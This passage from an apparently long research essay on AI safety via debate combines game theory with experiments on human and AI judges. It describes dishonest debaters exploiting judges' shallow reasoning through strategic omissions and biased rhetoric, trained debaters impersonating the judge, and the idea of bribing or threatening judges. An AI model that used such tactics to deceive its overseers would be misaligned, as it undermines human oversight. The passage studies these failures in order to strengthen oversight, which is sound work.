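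When people can see others' choices, they don't have to predict them, but at the high cost, one person who fails to reveal can still stop everyone below from revealing. At the low cost, more people have a reason to reveal regardless of what others do, so a single mistake does less damage. Another round of debate can also remove the need to predict, but one bad response can still spoil a long chain of claims.

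### Learning from someone who does nothing

In the dirty-faces game, players also have to learn from inaction, but nobody gains by misleading anyone. In the two-player version, Ann and Carl can each see the other's face but not their own, and they are told that at least one face is dirty. If Carl's face is clean, Ann knows at once that hers is dirty and should say so in the first period. If Carl's face is dirty, she has to wait. If he says nothing in the first period, he must have seen that her face is dirty, so she should say so in the second.

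Ann reasons that Carl would have spoken if her face had been clean, much as a judge reasons about Bob's silence. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) reports that about half of the people in each of two early experiments, by Weber (2001) and by Bayer and Chan (2007), couldn't manage even two steps of this reasoning. The share who could is close to the 44% who take two or more steps in the Poisson model when τ is 1.5.

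In a later experiment by Grehl and Tutić, people still made such mistakes when the other players were fully rational robots. So the mistakes aren't all due to doubts about other players, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Choo and Zhou found far fewer mistakes when a market mechanism selected the participants. Selecting judges with a similar mechanism might work better than testing them with a guessing game, but it would have to be tried with debates.

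Lin also reanalysed Bayer and Chan's data with a cognitive hierarchy model in which players learn about each other's levels during the game. This model fitted significantly better than a version without learning. If judges also learn this way, they may be able to use Bob's earlier turns to decide how much his later silence means.

### When an opponent has the missing evidence

So far, receivers have had to work out what silence means because nobody else could supply the evidence, but a debate has a second informed party who might. Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986) that competition can protect a decision maker who isn't strategically sophisticated, as long as the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

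Suppose two debaters argue for the two possible verdicts, and the judge would reach the right one after seeing all the evidence. The debater who wants the right verdict can win by revealing everything, and the other can't prevent this by staying silent. The judge can therefore get the answer right without thinking about anyone's motives or even noticing silence.

Hearing from two sides helps because their interests are opposed. If two salespeople both want to sell you the same car, neither has a reason to mention its faulty brakes. AI debate is zero-sum, so the debaters' interests are opposed unless they collude.

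The argument also needs both parties to know the relevant facts. Two copies of the same model should know roughly the same things, although an obfuscated argument may have a flaw that neither can find. The evidence has to be impossible to fake, which is true of a quotation the judge can look up but not of most arguments. Debaters need enough room to reveal everything that matters, and word limits often prevent this. The judge also has to understand the evidence, so the debaters must be able to reduce the dispute to something the judge can check.

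Experiments on competition show what happens when only some of these conditions hold. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) had 173 people at the University of Nottingham play a game like Jin and colleagues', without feedback. Some receivers faced one sender, and others faced two senders who each had a separate number. Receivers with two senders chose the one they preferred, and that sender had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money from the round.

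Competition led senders to reveal 41% of 2s instead of 25%, and 85% of 3s instead of 71%. Receivers earned more because they saw more numbers, but their guesses about hidden numbers didn't change significantly. Competition helped them without making them better at interpreting silence, much as Milgrom and Roberts would predict. Unlike Bob in a debate, though, neither sender could reveal what the other was hiding, because the two had different numbers.

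Competition can also make receivers less careful. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) found that sellers disclosed more when they had to compete, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Merely describing the situation as competitive changed how buyers behaved. Penczynski and colleagues think buyers saw competition as a safer environment and dropped their scepticism. Judges who hear that debate is designed to expose lies might become less sceptical too, which would be easy to test by describing the same debate differently to different judges.

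The experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, is closer to debate in some ways. Two senders knew the same number, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One always wanted the guess to be positive, and the other always wanted it to be negative. They could lie about the number, but bigger lies cost them more. In the comparison condition, only one sender could report.

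Decision makers were no better informed with two reports than with one. The two senders together spent about twice as much on lying as a single sender did, and each persuaded the decision maker less often. In theory, decision makers could have learned the truth in both conditions, but they sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little. Albertazzi and colleagues also describe other experiments in which senders could lie. In two, a second sender didn't lead to better decisions, while in another, people learned more from two senders than from one.

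These senders had opposed interests and the same information, but they couldn't prove anything. They sent their reports privately and couldn't respond to each other. If one reported 40 and the other reported −15, the decision maker knew that at least one of them was lying but couldn't check either report. In AI debate, Bob can show the judge where Alice's claim fails.

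## When the debaters reason further ahead than the judge

When there isn't room to show the judge everything that matters, the debaters choose what to show, and a debater who can predict the judge's reaction has an advantage.

This doesn't take very deep reasoning. As in the two-thirds game, the aim is probably to be only one step ahead. In the lease debate, Alice needs to know where the judge stops reasoning and go one step further. If most judges stop after one or two steps, three steps are enough for her.

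### A judge who ignores how the facts were chosen

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate with a judge of this kind. The world is a list of facts, called features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know the whole list. Each states an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature.

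At the end, the judge calculates the expected answer, b, from the features revealed. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second debater's reward is the negative of that. So each debater wants the judge's final belief to be close to their own answer and far from the opponent's.

The judge knows how common each feature is and makes no mistakes in checking or in applying Bayes' rule, but treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance. A footnote in the paper says that this ignores the possibility that the debaters selected their evidence strategically.

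For example, suppose the question is whether a used car passed all four parts of an inspection. Before the debate, the judge gives each part an independent 50% chance of having passed. In fact the car passed all four. Alice argues that it did, Bob argues that it didn't, and each has two turns. Alice shows that the brakes and the steering passed. Bob reveals the colour of the seats and the number of doors. The judge concludes that the chance that the other two parts both passed is only 25%, so Bob wins.

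A judge who took another step would ask why Bob was talking about the seats. One failed part would have won him the debate, so if there had been one, he would have shown it. This table compares the two judges, assuming that the second one knows that Bob has seen the results and wants to win:

| Turns for each debater | Belief if the judge ignores Bob's choice | Belief if the judge reads Bob's omission |
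|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Bob has nothing to lose by trying this, because with the second judge he loses no matter what he reveals, and with the first he wins unless Alice has at least three turns.

With four turns, Alice can show every part, and the judge reaches the right answer even without thinking about Bob. Kovařík and Carey proved this in general. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, either debater can show the judge all of them, so the judge gets the answer right. If it depends on one more feature than that, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Their example is like the inspection, except that passing is so rare that a judge who has seen every part but one pass still expects the last one to fail.

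Drawing inferences from what the debaters leave out doesn't always help the judge. Suppose a question depends on twelve independent pieces of evidence, and the judge starts at even odds. Two pieces are each four times as likely if Alice is right, and ten are each twice as likely if Bob is right. If each debater can present only two pieces, Alice multiplies the odds in her favour by 16 and Bob divides them by 4, so the judge gives Alice an 80% chance of being right. All twelve pieces together would lower that to about 1.5%. A judge who knows that both debaters showed their best evidence can tell that Bob's remaining pieces are no stronger than the ones he used, but not that he has eight of them. The judge needs more rounds, or some way for Bob to summarise all his evidence.

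The truth can also come close to winning in fewer rounds if most features matter little. Kovařík and Carey consider a version of debate in which each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters half as much as the one before. After N rounds, the error is at most L / 2^⌊√N⌋, where L is roughly the most the answer can vary and the brackets mean rounding down. After 16 rounds, the error is therefore at most a sixteenth of L.

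They also suggest a way to detect bad debates without a more sophisticated judge. If swapping who speaks first changes the rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects any unseen switch to be off. Each switch that a debater shows to be on reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. But the inspection debate would pass this test despite reaching the wrong result, because with two turns each, Bob wins whoever goes first.

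### Would a jury notice the omission?

No one knows how many real judges would notice that Bob was avoiding the subject, but the estimates from games can illustrate the range. Suppose that only people who take two or more steps notice, that they always draw the right conclusion, and that everyone else sides with Bob. If τ is 1.5, 56% of judges miss the omission. If three judges decide independently and vote, the majority is wrong when at least two of them miss it. The chance of that is 3q² − 2q³, where q is the share of judges who miss it, so here it is 59%. With Kneeland's figure of 71% at order 2 or above, 29% of judges miss the omission, and the chance of a wrong majority falls to 20%.

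| Who notices | One judge misses it | Majority of three misses it | Majority of nine misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take two or more steps, τ = 1.5 | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Kneeland's subjects at order 2 or above | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| Kneeland's subjects at order 3 or above | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Madrid students whose usual order was 3 or above | 81% | 91% | 98% |

A jury helps if most people notice the omission and harms if most people miss it, and a bigger jury strengthens either effect. This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry calls the first and simplest result of its kind.

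The second row is probably too optimistic, because interpreting an omission, like interpreting silence, seems to require order-3 reasoning. If so, the third and fourth rows apply, and voting makes things worse in both.

The calculation also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, although they all watch the same debate. Suppose 29% of judges miss an omission on average, but one debate in five has a subtle omission that 85% of them miss, and the other four have obvious ones that 15% miss. A majority of three would then be wrong in 24% of debates, compared with 20% if their mistakes were independent, and a majority of nine would be wrong in 20% instead of 9%. Adding judges therefore helps little when the omission is subtle, and because Bob chooses what to leave out, training would teach him to choose subtle omissions.

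AI judges have this problem too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge juries 89.61%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, so a vote could rarely correct them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine juries theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting systematic errors, which judges make predictably rather than at random. Diverse juries might reduce this risk, because people with different backgrounds may have different blind spots. But if the jurors share a bias, so will the majority, however large the jury is. Voudouris and colleagues also stress that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater could find, so good average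 results aren't enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists protection against systematic human error as an open problem for debate rules.

A diverse jury would help only if some jurors notice what the others miss. With τ at 1.5, a diverse jury whose members all stop after one step would still miss Bob's omission. Letting jurors talk might work better. If one juror who notices the omission can always convince the other two, the jury fails only when all three miss it. That happens 17% of the time when 56% of judges miss the omission, and 2% of the time when 29% do. But this is the best case, and a juror who sees a trick where there is none might be just as convincing.

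### How far ahead language models reason

Language models once seemed to be shallower strategists than people. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, got GPT-4 to simulate its opponents' reasoning before choosing in a guessing game. This raised its measured depth from 0.25 to 1.89, about the same as the 1.91 they gave for newspaper readers. (Their figure for the readers is lower than the τ of 3.0 given earlier, apparently because they worked it out from the average guess alone.)

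Newer models can reason much further ahead. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at depths from 1 to 10, while ring games for people usually measure depths up to about 4. They designed the games so that each depth required a different choice, and changed familiar ones so that the models couldn't repeat published solutions.

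In one game, five players in a ring each ask for an amount up to 20. A player earns a bonus for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, and a smaller bonus for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. The right choices at levels 0 to 5 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gets level 4 wrong.

Sometimes the researchers told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. At other times, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's earlier choices and had to work out the level itself. This table shows how often the models chose correctly, using the clearest of these histories for the last column:

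| Game | Told the level: Sonnet | Told the level: other three models | Level worked out from play: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |
| Ring of five players | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet's low scores are a little misleading, because the individual steps it took were correct. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short of the target, and it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time in every game.

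The last column matters more for debate, because nobody will tell a debater how deeply the judge reasons. In three of the four games, the models were much worse at working this out than the three stronger performers were when told the level. They did better when they wrote out what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet, for example, did this in only 6% of cases, but it was right in 40% of those and 19% of the rest.

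These aren't the strongest models available, and debaters could learn a lot about their judges during training. They may not even need to model the judge explicitly, since Bob in Kenton and colleagues' study learned to write long critiques from rewards alone.

A model that can reason to level 10 won't necessarily do so. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025), most of the eight models could respond correctly to opponents at quite deep levels when told to. When they chose their own depth in a guessing game against people, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4. Some reasoned further and then went back to a lower level. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did this in 37% of its attempts, and OpenAI's o3 in 21%.

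Their choices also depended on the opponent they were told they faced. In a separate experiment, five of the models most often chose level 2 when the opponent was described only as human. Six chose the equilibrium against an expert, and all eight chose it against themselves. Level 2 is the best reply to a person at level 1, so these models were already roughly predicting how people play and staying one step ahead. A debater would have to do the same with a judge, though a debate is less structured than a guessing game and the models' assumptions about people might be wrong.

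### Noticing that something is wrong

A judge who can't work out a debater's plan may still notice that the debater is behaving oddly. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, using artificial agents with a fixed depth of reasoning about others. An agent can't correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. To do so, it would have to model an opponent that is already modelling it, including its attempt to model that opponent, which leads to a paradox of self-reference.

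An agent that reasons more deeply can exploit this. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose a row and a column of a payoff table, but only the row player knows which of two tables is in use. The column player tries to infer the table from the row player's choices. A row player who can simulate that inference can choose rows that mislead the column player. The column player may be using Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumes that the row player isn't trying to deceive anyone.

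Alon and colleagues gave the shallower agent a way to detect anomalies. It compares the opponent's behaviour with what its own model predicts. If the two don't match, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In one of the two games, which is played repeatedly, one player offers to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The threat of refusal can deter unfair offers. In both games, deeper agents exploited shallower ones less when the shallower ones had this defence.

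A judge could use the same idea in the inspection debate. The judge could see that the colour of the seats is irrelevant to an inspection without reasoning about Bob's motives and, if allowed to ask questions, could ask Bob whether any part failed.

It is less clear what the judge should do if the suspicion remains. Kovařík and Carey mention that a judge might be allowed to ignore suspicious debates. Refusing a bad split of money hurts the person who offered it, but ignoring a debate helps whoever was about to lose, so Bob would have a reason to behave suspiciously whenever Alice was winning. Punishing the suspicious debater avoids this, but the judge has to be sure which debater is responsible.

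There is a little evidence from human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's arguments exploited a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Judges who said they had decided on the basis of inconsistencies sided with that debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the rest. With so few cases, the difference may be chance. Recognising a bias seemingly wasn't enough to resist it. Judges whose explanations alluded to one sided with the debater exploiting it in 8 of 13 cases, about the same rate as judges who noticed nothing. Judges who pointed to a flaw in the reasoning sided with that debater in 9 of 19.

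Too much suspicion is also a problem. Alon (2026) reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that agents who reason too much about others can start to see hidden motives that aren't there, much as in paranoia. A judge who reasons this way might decide that Bob mentioned the seats as a double bluff.

### Can the opponent explain the trick?

Supporters of debate can reply that the judge doesn't have to keep up with Bob, because Alice can. In self-play she is a copy of the same model, so she reasons as deeply as he does, and she loses if his trick works. She can tell the judge that Bob could have won the debate by showing a single failed part, and ask why he hasn't.

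Kovařík and Carey's debaters can't say this, because they may only reveal features. Kovařík and Carey consider broader claims critical to whether debate succeeds. The extra round in Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests that a reply helps a weak judge, but the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

But the reply works only if the judge can follow the explanation, so explaining can be a gamble when Alice isn't sure of that. Suppose each debater in the inspection debate has three turns. Alice can show that three parts passed, which leaves the judge at 50% and gives her an even chance of winning. Or she can show two and use her third turn to explain what Bob is doing, in which case she wins if the judge follows her and loses otherwise. She should explain only if more than half of judges would understand. Most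 people can probably follow this explanation. But experiments on persuasion have mostly tested arguments of one or two steps, and a debater trained against human judges would look for tricks that take longer to explain.

The judge also has to tell true explanations from invented ones, since Bob can falsely accuse Alice of hiding something. Suppose 56% of judges miss a real trick on their own, and a true explanation persuades half of them, so 28% still miss it. Suppose also that Bob sometimes invents a trick when Alice has been honest, and 28% of judges believe him. If real and invented tricks are equally common, judges will be wrong 28% of the time. Without any explanations or accusations, they would also be wrong 28% of the time, because they would miss 56% of the real tricks and make no mistakes in the other debates. Explanations therefore improve verdicts only if judges find true ones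 more convincing than false ones. This applies the original assumption, that lies are easier to refute than to tell, to claims about the debaters' motives.

Even a judge who can tell the difference may run out of patience. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where a dishonest debater can reveal an unlikely problem in one turn, and the honest debater needs several turns to show that it doesn't matter. In the inspection debate, Bob might reveal that the garage once lost its licence. Even though Alice understands what he is doing, she might need three turns to show that the garage got its licence back before the inspection.

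The reply also assumes the judge is still willing to listen. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater might bribe or threaten the judge, and that a threat can work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it. An equally capable opponent can call it a bluff, but a frightened judge may not want to risk ignoring it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether one of the debaters is arguing fairly, but warn that it may sometimes be harder to judge than the first. In the car example it would be easier, because the judge would only need to see that Bob could have won by showing one failed part. In the lease example, the judge would have to decide whether Alice worded a claim loosely by accident or as bait, and couldn't tell which from the lease itself.

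## What human judges do in debate experiments

Hundreds of people have judged debates in experiments, and researchers have measured how often the judges picked the right answer. Accuracy has ranged from about 52% to 88%, and it seems to depend a lot on how much the judge can check. The researchers didn't measure how many steps of strategic reasoning the judges took, but the judges' mistakes and explanations give some clues.

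### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

The first results came in 2022, when Parrish and colleagues held one-turn and two-turn debates in which people argued about hard reading-comprehension questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, these debates didn't make judges significantly more accurate.

A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates. They used questions about science-fiction stories. Most readers got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but everyone got them right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that a sentence or two could settle. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer to a judge who hadn't. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so one round could show the judge at most about 1.8% of the story. The software marked these quotations as genuine.

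The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

These conditions were good for learning how debaters behave. The judges had defended wrong answers themselves, and after every debate they found out who was right. In Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiment, feedback like this almost eliminated people's mistakes in interpreting silence.

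Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found even higher accuracy without such feedback. The debaters, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that seemed most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. The judges were 21 paid annotators, who gave 953 verdicts in the final test. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy in debates.

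The checked quotations probably explain much of this success. In a version with an AI judge, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the quotations. When debaters could only quote and not argue, accuracy was higher than with both. The debater with the right answer usually has better sentences to quote, so a judge can do well by comparing the quotations, without asking why either debater chose them. Human judges could therefore have reached 88% accuracy with very little strategic reasoning.

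### What the wrong verdicts reveal

Both teams also looked at why judges went wrong. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistakes. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for every wrong verdict. The most common problem in debates was weak arguments from the debater with the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

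When an honest debater misses evidence, deeper reasoning by the judge can make the verdict worse. Suppose one sentence in the story proves Alice right, but she overlooks it. A judge at step 2 will assume she would have quoted such a sentence if it existed, and will become more confident in the wrong answer. A judge who ignores what Alice left out at least avoids that mistake.

Stopping too early looks more like a failure of strategic reasoning. A judge who changes sides because of Bob's latest claim and then ends the debate is treating the claim as if it had survived an attack, when Alice never had a chance to answer it. Impatience could also explain this, although the researchers paid judges by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying.

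Another round also lowered a judge's score only slightly. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure should have continued if they expected another round to leave them more than about 82% sure.

Reading through wrong verdicts is a poor way to find cases where a judge failed to draw an inference from a debater's silence. Suppose Alice is right but offers only a vague quotation, while Bob, who has the whole story, goes three rounds without quoting anything that supports his answer. A judge at step 2 might notice this. A judge who doesn't will probably write that Alice's quotation was unconvincing, and a researcher will then blame the mistake on Alice's weak argument. Her argument did contribute to the mistake, but so did the judge's failure to consider what Bob left out.

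Right verdicts can hide a missed inference too, as the lease debate showed.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* has explanations for right and wrong verdicts alike. Its judges read debates about detective puzzles, and 242 of them explained their choice in a way the researchers could classify. The researchers started from the first dozen explanations and added a category whenever they met a significantly new kind of reasoning. These were the main reasons people gave:

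| Main reason | Judges |
|---|---|
| The suspect had the opportunity | 92 |
| Physical evidence | 56 |
| The suspect behaved suspiciously | 38 |
| One side argued better | 17 |
| A hunch, or no reason given | 17 |
| The suspect's motive or character | 11 |
| An inconsistency in a story or testimony | 9 |
| The judge's own circumstances | 2 |

None of the categories covers something a debater failed to say. The researchers also classified what each judge seemed to be trying to do, and only 41 of the 242 were evaluating the arguments. Most were thinking about the suspects rather than the debaters. This is only weak evidence that judges rarely interpret a debater's silence, because explanations were optional and judges may draw inferences they don't write down.

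### Judges who can't check the facts

Carro and colleagues analysed the verdicts of 507 people in five online experiments about science and technology. The judges had no source text and weren't allowed to look anything up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them and lost interest. One debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other claimed that nobody had managed to build a reliable one.

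A judge who had never heard of Concorde could still have learned something from how the second debater responded to it. Ignoring Concorde in the first round would mean little, because both debaters wrote at the same time, but ignoring it in the second and third rounds would be suspicious.

The researchers first asked participants about their general beliefs, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and made sure that about half began with a false belief. Among the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. If these 23 people had been guessing again, about 13 of them would have switched to the right answer, so the debates seem to have helped.

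Debate didn't help the judges enough to make them reliable. If 92 people each tossed a coin, they would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Among judges who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to only 44%. Consultancy was worse. The accuracy of its 80 judges fell from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The detective puzzles were hard too. About 52% of the 369 judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* picked the real culprit, going by the paper's figures. The puzzles may have been especially misleading because the researchers had one debater accuse the innocent person whom readers of the original story most suspected.

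| Experiment | What the judge could check | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | 49% | 58% |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Nothing | Not tested | 52% |

The questions, debaters and judges also differed, so the table doesn't prove that quotations explain the results. But judges who had to rely on the debaters' words didn't make up for the lack of quotations by reasoning well about the debaters' motives.

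Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy better when they had quotations. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time when they were at least that confident. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A developer who keeps only confident verdicts as training data would therefore gain a lot in some settings and nothing in others.

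### Voting and discussion

To test juries, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. A majority vote was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. Giving more weight to more confident people's votes raised both numbers by two, to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%).

This roughly matches jury theory, which predicts that three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will reach a correct majority 65% of the time. But voting didn't remove errors that the group shared. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members began with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time in groups where most began with the false one.

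In another experiment, discussion didn't make judges more accurate. Small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. About 5% of judges changed to the right answer, and about as many changed to the wrong one. This is evidence against the idea that one juror who notices an omission can explain it to the others, although these debates weren't designed to contain omissions that only some people would notice.

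AI judges sometimes did worse than that. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%, presumably because copies of one model find the same mistakes convincing. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%.

### Arguments designed to exploit a bias

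The detective experiment was mainly about rhetoric. Each of the 369 judges read a six-turn debate in which the debaters presented the facts, then their arguments, then rebuttals. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to that side's opening facts.

The manipulated side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

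The average hides a large difference between the speakers:

| Debate | Judges | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6-point figure is half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with debates without manipulation, rewriting the first speaker's arguments gained that speaker nothing, while rewriting the second speaker's gained about 21 points. With only 72 judges in the first row, some of this may be due to chance.

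The researchers also selected manipulations that were likely to work. They tested each manipulated debate on six AI models before showing it to people, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The average persuasive trick would probably have a smaller effect.

More importantly, the other debater couldn't respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the opponent's unchanged. If Alice's new argument contained a fallacy, Bob's rebuttal still answered her original argument. A judge at step 2 might trust Alice more, thinking that Bob would surely have pointed out such an obvious fallacy. That would be sensible in an ordinary debate but a mistake here. The experiment shows that rhetoric can influence judges when nobody exposes it, but it doesn't show how well an opponent could protect them.

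Noticing the manipulation may have helped people resist it. Of the 88 people who could say which side had used it, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. But people were asked this after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Experience in judging debates did not reliably protect people from the manipulation.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. If judges simply accepted whatever nobody had refuted, the second speaker should have had the advantage, because nobody could answer the last rebuttal. But the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier. The AI models got 5 of 12 unmanipulated verdicts right in the first two stories and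 8 of 12 in the other two, which suggests the first two weren't easier. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed would settle this.

### What another round adds

The early experiments with one or two turns failed and the later ones with three or more rounds succeeded, but the extra rounds may not be the reason. Experiments that varied only the number of rounds have used AI judges, and they don't show that going past two rounds helps. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and got the best accuracy after one or two. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak judge, became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about the same.

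Elasky and colleagues also found that most of debate's effect came from the first objection in their experiments on programming and logic puzzles. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether the debate ran in full or ended after the critic's first message.

In one of their examples, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The program accepted any total of at least n, and without a critic, the judge thought it was correct. The critic pointed out that the total can't be less than 2n − 1. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. The judge did this without another round and without having to work out what the critic wanted.

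Debate didn't help the other two pairs of models. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often didn't check what the critics said. In one pair, the judge did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancies but only 31% after debates. Having a critic seems to have made this judge less careful, much as competition between sellers made buyers more naive in an experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0, but the judge confidently rejected the objection, wrongly claiming that the program handled n = 0 separately.

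Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice answer Bob's critique gave no advantage with their normal AI judge. With the weakened judge, which could hardly solve the mathematics problems itself, the critique helped and Alice's rebuttal helped further. With both the critique and the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she did with the normal judge and a critique alone.

These results are consistent with each other if an extra round mainly helps judges who can't check the last statement themselves. A judge who can work out that the smallest total is 5 doesn't need a rebuttal, but other judges must either hear the other side's answer or guess from the debaters' behaviour who is right. For those judges, an extra round replaces some strategic reasoning only if the answer is easier to check than the objection.

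An extra round also gives debaters another chance to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict them. Word limits only partly restrained Bob. At 150 words, the loosest limit they tried, he began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

Without any critic, however, the hacking was worse. Alice learned to write comments in which she pretended to be the judge or a critic. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained comments like these.

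In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater might similarly understand the other side's trick and still fail to get the judge to see it.

### From AI judges to people

It is hard to say whether people would benefit more or less than AI judges from extra rounds. Most people can't trace a program's output as the better AI judges did, so they might need the rebuttal. But people get tired, and a second or third exchange might confuse them. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' fixed AI judge, people who judged thousands of debates might learn to recognise Bob's bluffs, at least if somebody told them which verdicts had been wrong.

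People and AI judges behave differently when they judge the same debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were right 88% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 76%. People were underconfident, and the model was overconfident. The set of debates that made Carro and colleagues' human judges more accurate also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% on those debates, though the drop may be due to chance. These two models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did.

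Long arguments may sway people too. The 11.1-point effect of extra length in the detective debates was close to statistical significance before the researchers corrected for testing four techniques. Debates with human judges might therefore need word limits too, but 150 words may not be the right limit for them.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and debaters were similar models, trained in similar ways. A person judging a much more capable AI system might fail in different ways. A trick that works by reasoning one step further than a human judge might never appear in training against an AI judge that reasons further than a person or falls for a simpler trick.

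### How to measure a judge's depth

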